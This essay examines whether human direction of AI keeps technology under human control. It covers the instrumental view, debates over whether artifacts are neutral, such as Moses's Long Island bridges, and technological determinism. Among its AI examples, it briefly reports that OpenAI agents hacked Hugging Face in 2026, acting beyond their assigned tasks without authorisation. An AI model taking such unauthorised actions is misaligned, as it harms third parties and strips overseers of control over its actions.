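# Whether human direction of AI use is enough to keep technology under human control

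## The view that people direct technology

According to the instrumental view of technology, a technology is only a means, and its benefit or harm depends on how people use it. Applied to artificial intelligence (AI), the view implies that AI stays under human control because machines have no will of their own and people decide what to do with them. The view is much older than AI, but people are disputing it again because companies now sell systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, and the heads of those companies disagree publicly about how much such systems should decide.

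### How its holders put it

The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li put the view perhaps most briefly, in a remark that Afifi-Sabet (2026) used as a title: *'Tools don't have independent values — their values are human values'*. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, applies the same idea to software that acts by itself for long stretches, saying that people should treat AI agents as tools and not as humanlike beings (Liang, 2026, *Nvidia's Huang says AI agents are tools, not humanlike beings*). Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, cites the Book of Genesis in support, arguing that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents" (Mills, 2026, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*).

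Much of what sounds like the instrumental view is a demand for human control, not a claim that it already exists. Satya Nadella, chief executive of Microsoft, says that advanced AI must remain under human control (Compton, 2026, *Microsoft CEO says superintelligence must remain 'under human control'*). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said in an interview that "if we can't align it we should not build it" (The News International, 2026, *Microsoft executives draw a red line*). Nobody would need to say this if people automatically controlled every tool. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has complained in a post of rivals who repeat that "AI should be just a tool" without "actually doing anything different in their products" (CP24, 2026, *Anthropic chief says claims that he wants humans to 'surrender' to AI*). The descriptive claim is stronger than these demands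 because it holds that human control already follows from what technology is and from who gives the instructions.

People can believe that humans are in charge without believing that tools are neutral. In *Magnifica Humanitas*, a papal letter on AI, Leo XIV (2026) wrote that technology is "never neutral", because it takes on the character of its designers, funders, regulators and users. He rejects the neutrality thesis, which holds that artifacts cannot embody moral values and that only their uses are good or bad. But he agrees with Li that a tool's values come from people, and he concludes that people share responsibility for what they build. His position is close to constructivism, which *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) contrasts with the instrumental view and with technological determinism, a family of claims that technology develops along its own path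 and that society must adapt to it. Constructivists hold that makers build their values into a technology, which then helps to shape the society that adopts it. In their view, society can still decide what to do with the technology, though existing norms and politics limit the choice.

People can be enthusiastic about technology without believing that people direct it. The investor Marc Andreessen's 2023 manifesto is extremely enthusiastic, but its hopes rest on markets and what Andreessen calls the "techno-capital machine", rather than on people choosing where technology goes. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compared the manifesto with texts from an institute that warns of human extinction and from another that studies AI's present harms. They concluded that all three camps present AI's path as more or less fixed. That description fits Andreessen, but it fits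 the last group poorly, since by Oldenburg and Papyshev's own account its members think people can reshape AI or refuse it.

### The beliefs underneath

In *Autonomous Technology* (1977) the American political theorist Langdon Winner traced the idea of mastery through technology back to Aristotle, who imagined a shuttle that could weave by itself, and to Francis Bacon. Bacon wanted science to extend "the power and dominion of the human race itself over the universe", and thought this a nobler ambition than ruling one's own country or conquering others. Underneath the tradition Winner found these beliefs:

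- People know best what they themselves have made.
- The things people make are under their firm control.
- Technology is neutral, a means to an end, and does good or harm according to how people use it.

On this view, people understand a technology because they made it. Whoever designed and assembled a thing knows how its parts fit together and how to take them apart. Makers also know their materials well, so they can explain the result. Aristotle ranked craft above mere experience because experts know why something works, not just that it works. People are also thought to control technology because they devise each instrument for an end they have already chosen. A good instrument may take time to find, but they expect no trouble from it afterwards. If the tool is also neutral, anyone judging its use need only consider the end.

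Winner called these propositions "conspicuously reasonable" and then reported why many writers had come to doubt them. Technical knowledge is so specialised that each person understands very little of the machinery that affects their life, and most people are helpless when it breaks. Weapons systems, freeways and power networks seemed to grow by their own momentum. Engineers had to add another layer of technology just to coordinate the networks they were already running.

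The point about knowledge is easy to answer, since a driver can steer without being able to repair a gearbox. The point about control is harder to answer, but Winner was largely summarising other critics, so his pages are better evidence that confidence in human control had declined than that control itself had declined.

### The argument in premises

Written out for AI, the instrumental view becomes an argument with three premises:

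1. Technology has no aims or direction of its own.
2. Every use of AI begins with a human decision, and that decision settles what the AI does.
3. Decisions that people take one by one add up to control of the whole.

Therefore technology, AI included, stays under human control.

Executives don't argue in numbered steps, and some of those above might reject a premise, but the argument needs every one. If technology had aims or a direction of its own, these would compete with human decisions. If human decisions did not settle what AI systems do, a person could start every use and still have little say in what followed. Without premise 3, the argument would cover only single uses, while its conclusion is about technology at large. Premise 2 also depends heavily on Winner's belief about makers' knowledge, which is not numbered here, because a decision can settle an outcome only if the person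 making it has some idea of what the machine will do.

### What "technology" and "control" mean

"Technology" can mean an artifact, such as a car, or a technique, such as driving. It can also mean a sociotechnical system, which is machines together with the people, rules and organisations that make them work. For cars, this system includes roads, fuel stations, licences, insurers, traffic police and the habits of pedestrians. With AI, the artifact is a trained model, which is a large file of numbers, and the techniques are the methods of training and instructing it. The sociotechnical system includes the company that runs the model, its data centres, its customers, the staff who check its output and the laws that apply to all of them.

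Huang's favourite comparison for AI is the car. In an interview for Boak (2026), *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says society needs 'new social norms'*, he argued that society will adapt to AI as it did to cars, though he also accepts a need for some regulation and safety standards. People once blamed cars for killing children, and society responded with sidewalks, crosswalks and an end to play in the streets. This history can be read as people taking charge of a dangerous machine, or as people rearranging their streets and their children's lives to suit it. Although Huang talks about tools, his comparison is about a system. A parked car has no aims, but this tells us little about whether the whole arrangement of cars, roads and suburbs has a direction that nobody in particular gave it.

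"Control" is similarly ambiguous. People direct a system when they decide to build, deploy or instruct it. To control it, they must also be able to choose an outcome knowingly, and to correct or reverse it. Someone who drives onto black ice has directed the car into the skid but does not control it. According to Anthropic's filing for its stock market debut, quoted by CP24, the company's AI model, Claude, wrote over 90 percent of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026. Anthropic's staff direct that work, since they chose to hand it over and could choose otherwise. Whether they control it depends on how well they understand the code and how readily they could undo a mistake in it, which the percentage doesn't measure.

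A society's control of technology also differs from the sum of its members' control, and a society can be strong in one and weak in the other. On a motorway at rush hour, every driver may steer well, brake in time and have chosen the fastest route to work, yet together they produce a traffic jam. None of them chose the jam or can end it, and a driver who turns back only loses the morning. A city government may be able to control the traffic, because it can charge for the road at peak hours or run more trains.

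People who call for "human control" of AI often don't specify which of these they mean. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wants "people to have the agency over the future", as quoted by Mills, which could mean each person's freedom to use AI or a public's power to set its course. Amodei more clearly means control by society, since he wants AI to remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", according to Castro (2026) in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. Dean Ball, who leads a policy team at OpenAI, doubts that even working elections would be enough to keep people in control. Ball (2026), in *Introducing Intelligence Age*, argued that rulers have always needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and taxpayers, and that automation could remove that need. People might then lose their influence even while they continued to vote.

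### AI agents, training and alignment

Programmers write a conventional program line by line. If a car's software applies the brakes when a sensor reading passes some value, an engineer can find the line responsible and ask its author why it is there. Developers of current AI systems instead set up a network with a very large number of adjustable values, then choose data for it and a score, such as how accurately it predicts the next word of a text. An algorithm repeatedly adjusts the values in whatever direction improves the score. Later rounds of training use other scores, such as which of two answers human raters prefer or whether code passes its tests.

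The network's behaviour roughly matches what the developers aimed for, but they did not write it. They have to test the network, or study its internal workings with methods that are still imperfect, to find out what it will do in an unfamiliar situation. In Aristotle's terms, they know that it works but only partly why. This does not by itself mean that they lose control, since people rode horses and brewed beer for thousands of years with a similarly partial understanding.

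An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little step-by-step instruction. Usually a trained model runs in a loop. The model receives the goal and chooses an action, such as running a command or opening a web page. Ordinary software carries out the action and returns the result, which the model uses to choose the next action. A person who asks an agent to repair a faulty program may make one decision, while the agent takes two hundred steps. Agents can also take steps that nobody expected. In the summer of 2026, agents developed by OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ball wrote that the incident showed agents acting beyond their assigned tasks, in ways their operators had neither anticipated nor authorised.

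Suleyman's verb "align" refers to alignment, the degree to which a technical or social system does what the people concerned want. The definition doesn't specify who those people are, and a developer, a customer and a bystander can easily want conflicting things. Alignment also differs from control. A driverless taxi that always takes its passengers where they want to go is well aligned with them even if they can't reach a brake pedal.

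Some people would accept that trade. Mills reported that a number of Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand authority to far more capable systems, and that many of them think it should. Proponents compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that it makes sense for people to drive much less once the cars are statistically safer. Amodei has said he would like to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI, but that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they decide worse. He calls it absurd to suggest that he wants humans to surrender their free will. People disagree partly about how much control matters when alignment is good, and partly about whether anyone could verify good alignment, or restore it after a failure, once humans had given up control.

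### What would refute each premise

If a premise is false, the argument fails, but its conclusion may still be true, because people might control AI in some other way, such as through law or treaty. The argument also fails if its terms change meaning between the premises and the conclusion. For example, even if artifacts have no aims and people direct their use, it does not follow that a society controls a sociotechnical system.

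Premise 1, that technology has no aims or direction of its own, could be false in two ways. Technology as a whole would have its own direction if it developed in much the same way whatever people wanted and whatever institutions they built. A particular AI system would have its own aim if it steadily pursued an end that nobody had given it and changed its methods when people blocked it. A malfunction or a biased design would not be enough to refute the premise, because a car with failed brakes has no aim, and a tool can carry its maker's values without having one.

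Premise 2 joins two claims. The first, that a human decision lies behind whatever an AI does, is almost impossible to refute. Even if one agent starts another, a defender can point to the person who started the first agent, or to the company that built it. But a claim that fits every possible case gives little assurance about any of them. The assurance has to come from the second claim, that the human decision determines what the AI does. Evidence against it would be cases in which the person who gave the instruction could not reasonably have foreseen what the system went on to do, or found out too late to stop it. A handful of accidents would weaken the premise, but to refute it, critics would need to show that such cases regularly result from how people build and use these systems.

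A counterexample to premise 3, that separate decisions add up to control of the whole, must be a case in which no individual decision goes wrong. The traffic jam is a small example of a collective action problem, in which each party's best choice leads to a result that all of them like less than another they could have reached, but it is temporary. In a serious counterexample, people would choose freely and with good information, AI systems would do what their users asked, and the lasting result would be one that most of those users reject and cannot reverse through separate choices. A defender of the premise could answer that users might reverse it together, by voting or making rules. That may well be true, but a defender who says so gives up premise 3, which is about decisions people make one by one.

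## Whether tools are neutral

People who call AI a tool usually assume that tools are neutral. Noam Chomsky reportedly compared technology to a hammer, which can build a house or crush a skull. The mathematician Hannah Fry wrote that no object or algorithm is good or evil in itself. Her example was GPS, which began as a way to launch nuclear missiles and now helps people deliver pizzas. Heyndels (2023) quotes both remarks in *Technology and Neutrality* and observes that philosophers rarely argue for neutrality, though many people take it for granted.

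Premise 2 of the argument for human control relies on tools being neutral, although neutrality is not one of the three premises. If a design favours some uses over others, its maker has settled part of the outcome before the user decides anything.

### The thesis, stated exactly

"Technology is neutral" is too vague to test, so Heyndels narrows it. The narrower claim concerns artifacts, meaning things people make on purpose to perform some function, rather than whole sociotechnical systems. It covers moral values such as fairness, but not beauty or convenience. In its strong form, this neutrality thesis holds that no artifact could embody moral values.

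A single possible counterexample would refute the strong form, so a critic can reject it while agreeing that most hammers are neutral. Weaker forms are harder to refute. Someone might accept that artifacts embody values but hold that these values always conflict and cancel out. Heyndels doubts that anyone could do this arithmetic, or that the sum would be zero every time. Someone could also claim only that many artifacts happen to be neutral. Few critics would object, but this does little to support the instrumental view, because it leaves open whether AI is one of those artifacts. A version about sociotechnical systems would be harder to defend than any of these, since the people in such systems clearly have values.

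### Winner's two claims

The best-known argument against the neutrality of tools is Langdon Winner's *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). Winner used "politics" to mean arrangements of power and authority among people, and argued that technical things can be political in two ways.

People sometimes settle a dispute by choosing a design. In the mid-1880s Cyrus McCormick II, whose Chicago factory made reaping machines, was fighting a union of skilled iron moulders. The factory spent about $500,000 on moulding machines that unskilled workers could run. The machines made worse castings at a higher cost, and the factory abandoned them after three years, but by then McCormick had broken the union.

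A design can also shift power without anyone intending it. Researchers at the University of California developed a mechanical tomato harvester that cost more than $50,000, so only large growers could use it. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, while the harvest grew, and by the late 1970s some 32,000 jobs had disappeared. Winner stressed that nobody had accused the developers of a plot. He also blamed neglect, not malice, for the buildings, buses and sidewalks that kept many disabled Americans out of public life.

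Winner's other claim is that some technologies require, or at least favour, a particular form of authority. Friedrich Engels had argued that cotton mills, railways and ships at sea need strict subordination no matter who owns them. Winner's clearest example is the atom bomb, which any state, democratic or not, must keep under a rigid chain of command. Solar power, by contrast, may suit local self-government without requiring it. Winner left many cases open, including railways and refineries, which central managers have usually run but workers might run themselves. He also thought the authority a technology needs can depend on circumstances, since a ship that may need a captain at sea needs only a caretaker at the dock.

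McCormick could have bought other machines, but a state that wants a bomb can't choose a version that works without the hierarchy. It can only choose whether to have one. Power and moral value are different, so a defender of neutrality could accept all this and still deny that the bomb embodies a value. But it would be odd to keep saying that everything depends on use, since the bomb requires its chain of command even if nobody ever uses it.

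### The bridges on Long Island

Winner's best-known example is the low overpasses on Long Island's parkways. Robert Moses, who built much of New York's road and park system, put up about two hundred of them, a few with only nine feet of clearance at the kerb. Winner says Moses wanted to keep twelve-foot buses off the parkways, and so keep poor and black New Yorkers, who mostly travelled by public transport, away from Jones Beach.

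Winner took the story from Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses. *Do Politics have Artefacts?* (Joerges, 1999) found that the evidence about Moses's intentions consisted of two interviews, one with an engineer who had worked for him and one with a regional planner who had noticed the low bridges and drawn his own conclusion. Parkways throughout the United States excluded buses and trucks anyway, with one apparent exception near Washington, and higher bridges would have cost much more. The Columbia historian Kenneth Jackson also rejects the story. In History News Network's *Fact Check*, he cites the landscape architect in charge of the bridges, who attributed their height to cost.

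Buses reached the beach by other roads. City Journal's *A Bridge Too Far* mentions a 1937 schedule with several daily routes from Flushing, in Queens. *Do artefacts have ambivalence?* (Woolgar and Cooper, 1999) also includes a bus timetable. According to Berry (2015), writing on a mailing list for historians of computing, Woolgar and Cooper had discussed publishing the timetable alone as "the shortest definitive refutation ever published". A timetable refutes the claim that people without cars could not get to the beach, but Moses may still have wanted buses off his parkways.

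Measurements later supported part of the story. Thomas Campanella, a historian of city planning who had doubted it, compared the 20 original overpasses on Moses's Southern State Parkway with 20 on three other parkways of the same period. His figures, quoted in *The low-down on Robert Moses and the Southern State* (Braverman, 2017), show an average clearance of 2.73 metres on the Southern State, against 2.94, 3.08 and 3.13 metres on the others. Campanella concluded that Caro's engineer had probably told the truth. The bridges do seem to have been unusually low, but low bridges are also cheaper to build, and Campanella found that Moses had planned bus stops at another of his beaches. The existing ban on buses doesn't clear Moses either, because officials can repeal a ban much more easily than they can raise a bridge. Moses was a bigot by most accounts, but his intention for the bridges remains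 unproven.

Woolgar and Cooper thought that nobody could ever settle the matter, and called the story a kind of urban legend. Joerges replied in *Scams cannot be busted* (1999) that Moses's intentions had never been his main concern, because he doubted Winner's general claim for any artifact. In his view, structures get their social effects from the rules about who may use them, and only rarely, in trivial ways, from their shape. This fits the parkways well, since the ban would have kept buses off them however high the bridges were. But it fits a flight of steps poorly, because a wheelchair user may have the legal right to enter a building and still be unable to climb to the door.

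So the general claim does not depend on the Moses example. James Sumner, in the same exchange as Berry, pointed out that only three paragraphs of Winner's essay concern the bridges, and thought its argument about nuclear power stronger. The examples of the harvester and the inaccessible buildings do not depend on anyone's secret motives. Heyndels adds that even an imaginary bridge could refute the strong thesis, because that thesis is about what is possible. This is true only if a bridge built from such a motive would embody a value, which the American philosopher Joseph Pitt denies.

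### Where in a bridge is the value?

Suppose that Moses did exactly what Caro reported. Pitt argued in 2014 that the bridges would still contain no racism. Boaz Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* (2021), sets out the argument like this:

1. Artifacts embody values in a non-trivial sense only if people can identify those values empirically from the artifacts.
2. People cannot identify values empirically from artifacts.
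3. Therefore artifacts either embody no values or embody them only in a trivial sense.

To defend the second step, Pitt asks his critics to look at a drawing of an overpass and point to the value. They can point to the number that gives the height, but the drawing has many other numbers, including the depth of the roadbed, and Pitt sees no principled way to pick out one of them as a human value. He sees bricks and stones in the finished bridge, and he asks of the values, "do they have colors? How much do they weigh?" He also asks whose values they would be. A university president may see a football stadium as a source of prestige, while the players see it as a step towards a career.

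Pitt uses the "trivial sense" to mean that people weigh values whenever they decide anything. An engineer choosing between two ways of casting a concrete ceiling has to balance safety against cost, but so does everyone who makes a decision under risk, so this balancing isn't special to technology. Pitt treats a value as an endorsement that moves people to act, and Pitt (2004) had already argued in *Ethical Colonialism* that values belong to people. On this view, a user's choices reveal the user's values, not the tool's.

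Miller rejects both steps. He argues against the first that built-in values often work precisely because people fail to notice them. For example, bars between the seats of a city bench keep homeless people from lying down, but most passers-by never think about them. He answers the second with a test, under which an artifact embodies a value if it has a value-laden function, if it needs certain physical features to perform that function effectively, and if nothing else reasonably justifies those features. He also argues that this result is not trivial, because artifacts last. Moses built his parkways when racial segregation was common and eugenics was respectable science, and the bridges are still there even though attitudes have changed a great deal.

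Miller accepts Winner's account of the bridges for the sake of argument. He needs to, because if Moses kept them low to save money, the low clearance has another reasonable justification, and Miller's test no longer shows that the bridges embody racism.

Heyndels agrees with Miller's conclusion but thinks that his arguments mostly fail. Pitt's first step requires only that a suitably qualified person could identify a value, not that everyone could. A historian or designer can work out what the bars on the bench are for, even if many people walk past without realizing it, so values that are hard to notice are not counterexamples. Miller also appeals to artifacts that convey a value, such as a danger sign, whose shape and reflective surface help make it safe. Pitt can answer that the painted metal does not itself value safety and that readers supply the meaning.

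Heyndels argues that Pitt's real mistake is to treat an artifact as only a physical object. Someone who knew all of a hammer's dimensions and materials still couldn't tell that it was a bad hammer without knowing what hammers are for. A proper description of an artifact therefore includes its function and its makers' intentions, which researchers routinely identify. Biologists establish what hearts do, historians use archives to find out what planners wanted, and sociologists uncover functions that nobody intended, such as a totem pole's strengthening of a group's identity.

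Heyndels derives a technology's values from its functions by asking whether its makers' purpose was morally good or bad, and whether most of its actual use deserves the same judgement. By this standard, the gas chambers of the Holocaust embody evil, and the sea dikes of the Netherlands embody the value of safety. Unintended functions can count too. In 2009 a video showed an HP camera following a white woman's face but not a black man's. Heyndels argues that such a product goes against fairness because it contributes to inequality, even if its designers meant no harm.

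Pitt could reply that all these discoveries are about people, specifically what the makers wanted and what the users did. Heyndels partly grants this by deriving an artifact's values from human intention or culpable carelessness, and by allowing those values to change if most people begin to use the artifact differently. This places much of the value in use, as Pitt did. To some extent, they disagree about what "embody" means.

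Pitt and Miller also disagree about whether technology can make people do things. Pitt insists that machines don't make anyone do anything. Miller answers that a wall around a luxury housing complex makes the neighbours walk around it. Miller is right about the wall, whatever one thinks about where values reside, and such effects on behaviour matter more than that debate to the question of human control.

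### A knife, a gun, a speed bump and a language model

A kitchen knife is the best example of a neutral tool because it cuts equally well for a cook and a murderer. Critics can concede this, since they need only one tool that isn't neutral to refute the claim that all tools are.

Guns are weaker evidence about whether tools are neutral than either side tends to suppose. Their function, to wound or kill at a distance, is narrower than cutting, but people use them to rob, to hunt and to defend themselves, so the answer to Heyndels's question about most actual use may differ between countries. People also experience carrying a gun differently. Miller had an M-16 for about three years in a non-combat military role and felt as though he were carrying a heavy broomstick. He contrasts this with Geoffrey Canada, who carried a gun as a teenager in the South Bronx, felt like a superhero, and knew that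 he would sooner or later pull the trigger if he kept it. Santa Clara University's *Time to re-think a bad slogan* describes this as habituation, in which a gun does not compel its owner to kill, but having one can incline the owner to act in certain ways.

Guns also change who can threaten whom. *On Guns and other Devices* points out that the upper class in feudal Japan learned from childhood to kill with a sword, and that an untrained commoner with a gun could undo that advantage. The essay suggests that Japan's rulers suppressed guns for this reason, though Joerges lists a popular version of that history as another good story with poor evidence. Whether or not the rulers did so, guns could undo the advantage of sword training, and a society full of guns has a different balance of power even when nobody fires one.

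A speed bump passes both tests easily. Councils install it to make drivers slow down, it does so, and a ridge across the road has no other reasonable justification. It also works on drivers who don't care about safety, because they care about their suspension. They can still speed, but only by accepting a risk of damage that the council has imposed. The bump slows ambulances just as much, which its designers presumably did not want.

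The maker of a language model can train its defaults, meaning what it does when a user hasn't specified otherwise. For example, the maker may train it to refuse to help make a poison, or to recommend a doctor when someone describes chest pain. These defaults have purposes that anyone can judge morally, and the maker chooses them so that the model will not be equally useful for every end. The strong neutrality thesis is very hard to maintain for such a model, and a company that advertises its model's safety can hardly also claim that the model is a neutral instrument.

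Pitt's challenge to point to the value has some force here, because nobody can find the refusal just by looking at the model's numbers. But testers can find it by asking the model questions, just as a biologist can learn what an organ does without finding a label on it.

Makers can also build in defaults they never chose. Miller recounts that early colour film had many pigments for light skin and few for dark skin, and that photo developers calibrated their colours against a standard card showing a white woman. Pictures of people of colour often came out wrong. Similarly, if the people who rate a model's answers during training mostly share one culture's idea of a polite or balanced answer, users everywhere may get answers that follow it by default.

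A model is more flexible than a speed bump, since users can change many defaults just by asking. Its maker can also change a default for every user at once. This weakens Miller's point about durability but gives the maker much wider influence than any road builder has. Some defaults are also hard to notice. A person who asks for a summary of a political dispute gets facts they did not select, and may not realise that any selection took place. Training can also produce behaviour that the maker did not want, but whether this ever amounts to an aim of the system's own is a separate question.

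### Which people decide

These examples refute the strong neutrality thesis, but none of them gives a tool an aim, so they don't refute premise 1, that technology has no aims or direction of its own. Nor do they refute Fei-Fei Li's remark that the values of tools are human values, which Heyndels could accept almost word for word.

Pitt worries that people who deny that tools are neutral will blame machines for what people do. But Miller notes that arms dealers use the claim of neutrality to escape blame, and that Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, presented himself at Nuremberg as a man concerned only with technical matters. If a tool's design makes some uses more likely, its designers bear more responsibility, but its users are still responsible for what they do with it.

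Premise 2, that a human decision settles what the AI does, needs amending. There are usually several decisions by different people, and the user's may be the least important. When a council installs a speed bump, drivers lose a little control over their speed and residents gain some control over their street. When a company trains a model to refuse a request, the company gains control at the user's expense, perhaps for good reason. Humans direct the outcome in both cases, but that doesn't mean any particular person gets to decide how AI is used.

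Control is in more doubt when nobody chose the effect, or when the people who chose it are long dead. Winner thought that societies have by far the most freedom when they first introduce a technology, and that they lose it as money and habits build up around the initial choice. The builders of the New York subway directed every part of its construction and left a maze of stairs and narrow platforms that many disabled people can't use. Miller considers it practically impossible to make the whole system accessible now, because workers would have to dig up much of it and move the water, power and communication lines. Miller may be too pessimistic, since a city can add lifts one station at a time. By contrast, when disabled Americans campaigned against inaccessible streets and buildings in the 1970s, the country began to rebuild them fairly quickly. The public wanted to correct the same fault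 in both cases, but it had much more control over the streets than over the subway because cutting a kerb is cheap and digging a subway is very expensive.

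## Whether technology has a direction of its own

Scholars mostly use "technological determinism" as a term of criticism. In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe objected that it had become a way to dismiss claims, and proposed using it more neutrally. The term covers claims about technology's autonomy and claims about its power to shape society, and someone can accept one kind without the other. A historian might think that nobody could have prevented the telephone but that it changed social life very little. Another might think that people chose freely to build motorways, which then changed nearly everything about where people lived.

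Premise 1 of the argument for human control holds that technology has no aims or direction of its own. People who dispute it may be making any of these claims:

1. Inventions come in a fixed order.
2. Whatever people can build, they will build.
3. Technology dictates social change.
4. Technology has a purpose.

In Dafoe's terms, the claims about order and inevitability concern autonomy, and the claim about social change concerns shaping. Evidence for any of these claims is not evidence that technology has a purpose, because a purpose requires something that aims at a result. Everyday language makes this easy to forget. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* discusses US senator Bernie Sanders's October 2025 video "AI could wipe out the working class". The video's title presents AI as the actor, although employers would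 be replacing the workers.

### Drift and the technological imperative

In *Autonomous Technology*, Winner described two ways in which technical change can escape people's control without any purpose behind it.

Winner calls one of them technological drift, in which consequences that nobody planned accumulate and people accept them as progress. Inventors rarely know what they have started. Charles Babbage did not foresee what people would later do with calculating machines, and Philo Farnsworth had only a limited sense of what television would mean for society. Winner admits that this uncertainty is older than modern technology, since the Athenian poet Solon warned that nobody can tell how an action will end. But he thinks people could have foreseen many of the consequences that surprised them. For example, they could have predicted that cities would get louder, and limited the noise before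 it threatened anyone's health.

Winner thinks people have come to expect technology to do more than they ask of it. They count on unplanned benefits and accept unplanned harms in return. He says these harms are "not not intended", meaning that the original plan seldom included anything to prevent them. He calls this pattern "voluntary determinism" and says it suits people as long as they don't insist on knowing the outcome too early. By his account, children had been watching television for almost thirty years before social scientists treated its effects on them as a respectable question.

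Drift depends on people going along with it, and they sometimes refuse, so it is a poor example of a direction that belongs to technology. In most countries, for example, regulators require a company to test a new medicine on patients before selling it, so that its effects are known early. Winner doubted that more research would be enough to solve the problem for other technologies, because it was taboo to propose limiting innovation by planning. Even the National Academy of Sciences, in a report on how to assess new technologies, insisted that it was not looking for ways to "curb or restrain" them.

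What Winner calls the technological imperative is harder to reject: "technologies are structures whose conditions of operation demand the restructuring of their environments." A technology may require other machines and skills, as cars require fuel stations and mechanics, or resources that nobody needed before. For example, there was no shortage of hearts until surgeons learned to transplant them. Winner takes his largest example from the historian David Landes. Textile machines needed power, which meant coal and steam engines. The machines and engines needed iron, which took more coal to make. Moving these goods required railways and steamships, which needed still more iron and coal.

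Winner's imperative is conditional. If people want something and have chosen a means to it, they must also supply whatever the means needs, or they won't get what they want. A human decision therefore starts the process, as premise 2 says. But the people who decide seldom know everything the decision will require, and by the time they find out, they may depend on the machine for much else. Winner compares this to having a child. He adds that the requirements take on moral force, so that in a society that runs on electricity, anyone who objects to another power station looks stupid or malicious. Countries that want to industrialise may even meet the requirements in advance, by loosening the ties of family and clan to make room for machines they don't yet have.

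AI has requirements of this kind too. A company that wants to run large models needs data centres, which need chips, cooling and electricity, so a decision to automate some office work can end in an argument about a power line. The imperative does give change a direction, because each requirement narrows what can sensibly come next. But this direction comes from an earlier choice, and a society that had chosen a different technology would have faced different requirements. (Winner goes further elsewhere in the book, arguing that people adjust their ends as well as their surroundings, which he calls reverse adaptation.)

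### The Mechanize essay

Some people deny that a society could have chosen very differently. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, argued that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order", whatever it decides now. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which barriers can only delay. They founded Mechanize, a company that sells automation and wants to automate the whole economy, so they have an obvious interest in the conclusion, though this doesn't make it wrong.

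Much of their evidence is about simultaneous invention. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain reportedly ran their first jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephone designs. The sociologist Robert Merton thought that such multiple discoveries were the normal pattern in science and that discoveries made only once needed explaining. In a more recent case, Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough computing power to train a model like OpenAI's GPT-4 first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

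These cases are good evidence that most inventors are replaceable. If Bell had fallen ill, Americans would still have had telephones. But the cases don't show that what a society wants makes no difference, because the rival inventors had read much the same science, hoped to sell to similar customers and lived under similar patent laws. Whittle and von Ohain, for example, both worked in countries that were rearming.

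A better test would compare societies that had no contact with each other. Barnett and colleagues choose the Spanish and the Aztecs, whose civilisations developed separately for over 10,000 years before Hernán Cortés arrived in 1519. Both peoples irrigated and terraced their fields, laid out cities in grids around public plazas, dyed cotton cloth, used currency and built monuments in stone. Both had a monarch, a hereditary nobility, tax officials and professional soldiers. Barnett and colleagues conclude that a problem societies face often has only one efficient solution.

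This is the right kind of evidence, but there is very little of it. The peoples of Europe and Asia traded with and copied one another for thousands of years, so they don't count as separate trials. Even writing, a favourite example of convergence, was invented independently only three or four times, according to an essay in the magazine Asterisk. A list of similarities also can't show how many differences its compilers left out. The Inca, for example, governed an empire of millions without anything scholars can read as writing, and kept their records on knotted cords.

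### What has to come before what

The claim about order is partly true because many inventions are made out of earlier ones. The essay in Asterisk describes an attempt to map these dependencies in a "historical tech tree", which so far has more than 1,550 technologies, from stone tools to robotaxis, and over 1,700 connections between them. The tree is a directed acyclic graph, meaning that each connection points from an earlier technology to a later one and no chain of connections leads back to where it started.

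A graph like this fixes the order of two technologies only if a chain of links connects them. Lenses come before telescopes in any possible history. But if neither of two inventions depends on the other, either can come first, and the number of possible orders grows very quickly as more such inventions are added. Ten inventions that all need glass, but don't need one another, could appear in 10! = 3,628,800 different orders.

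Inventions can also arrive long after they become possible. Egyptians had water clocks at least 3,500 years ago, and glass-blowing began about 2,000 years ago in the Middle East, so a Roman craftsman probably had everything needed to make an hourglass. But the earliest evidence of one is an Italian painting from 1338, a few decades after Europeans built the first fully mechanical clocks. Older hourglasses may have existed and left no trace, but a gap of more than a thousand years is hard to reconcile with Barnett and colleagues' claim that invention follows quickly once the prerequisites are in place.

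The tree also contains links that were not necessary. In 1874 the astronomer Pierre Janssen built a revolving camera to photograph Venus crossing the sun, borrowing the mechanism from Samuel Colt's revolver. Janssen's camera inspired another, which probably inspired Thomas Edison's movie camera, but cinema could very likely have developed without handguns. The tree's compiler accepts that nobody can use it to predict the next big technology.

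### Unused wheels and a false alarm

Luke Drago replied to Barnett and colleagues point by point in *Technocalvinism*. Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing AI models that each serve one person, so he too has a product to sell. His title compares their view to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides who will be saved before anyone is born.

Drago's best-known counterexample is the wheel. Mesoamericans put wheels on toys but not on carts, even though the Maya built raised, paved roads, one of them more than sixty miles long. Historians often explain this by the lack of animals to pull a cart. Drago answers that people can push wheelbarrows, and that the Inca had llamas but loaded goods onto the animals' backs. However, the toys show that Mesoamericans did invent the wheel, as Barnett and colleagues would predict. So the example counts against the claim that people will build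 whatever they can, but is little evidence about the order of inventions. The llamas may also be weak support for Drago's case, since Inca roads climbed mountains by flights of steps, where a cart is not much use.

Drago also points to techniques that people lost. In the second century BC the Greeks built a geared computer for tracking the heavens, and nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD. Roman concrete disappeared for nearly two thousand years. These losses are hard to reconcile with the view that technology always advances in a set direction. A determinist can answer that engineers eventually caught up with the Greeks and Romans, so the losses were only delays. Drago replies that this prediction can never be proved wrong because it sets no deadline.

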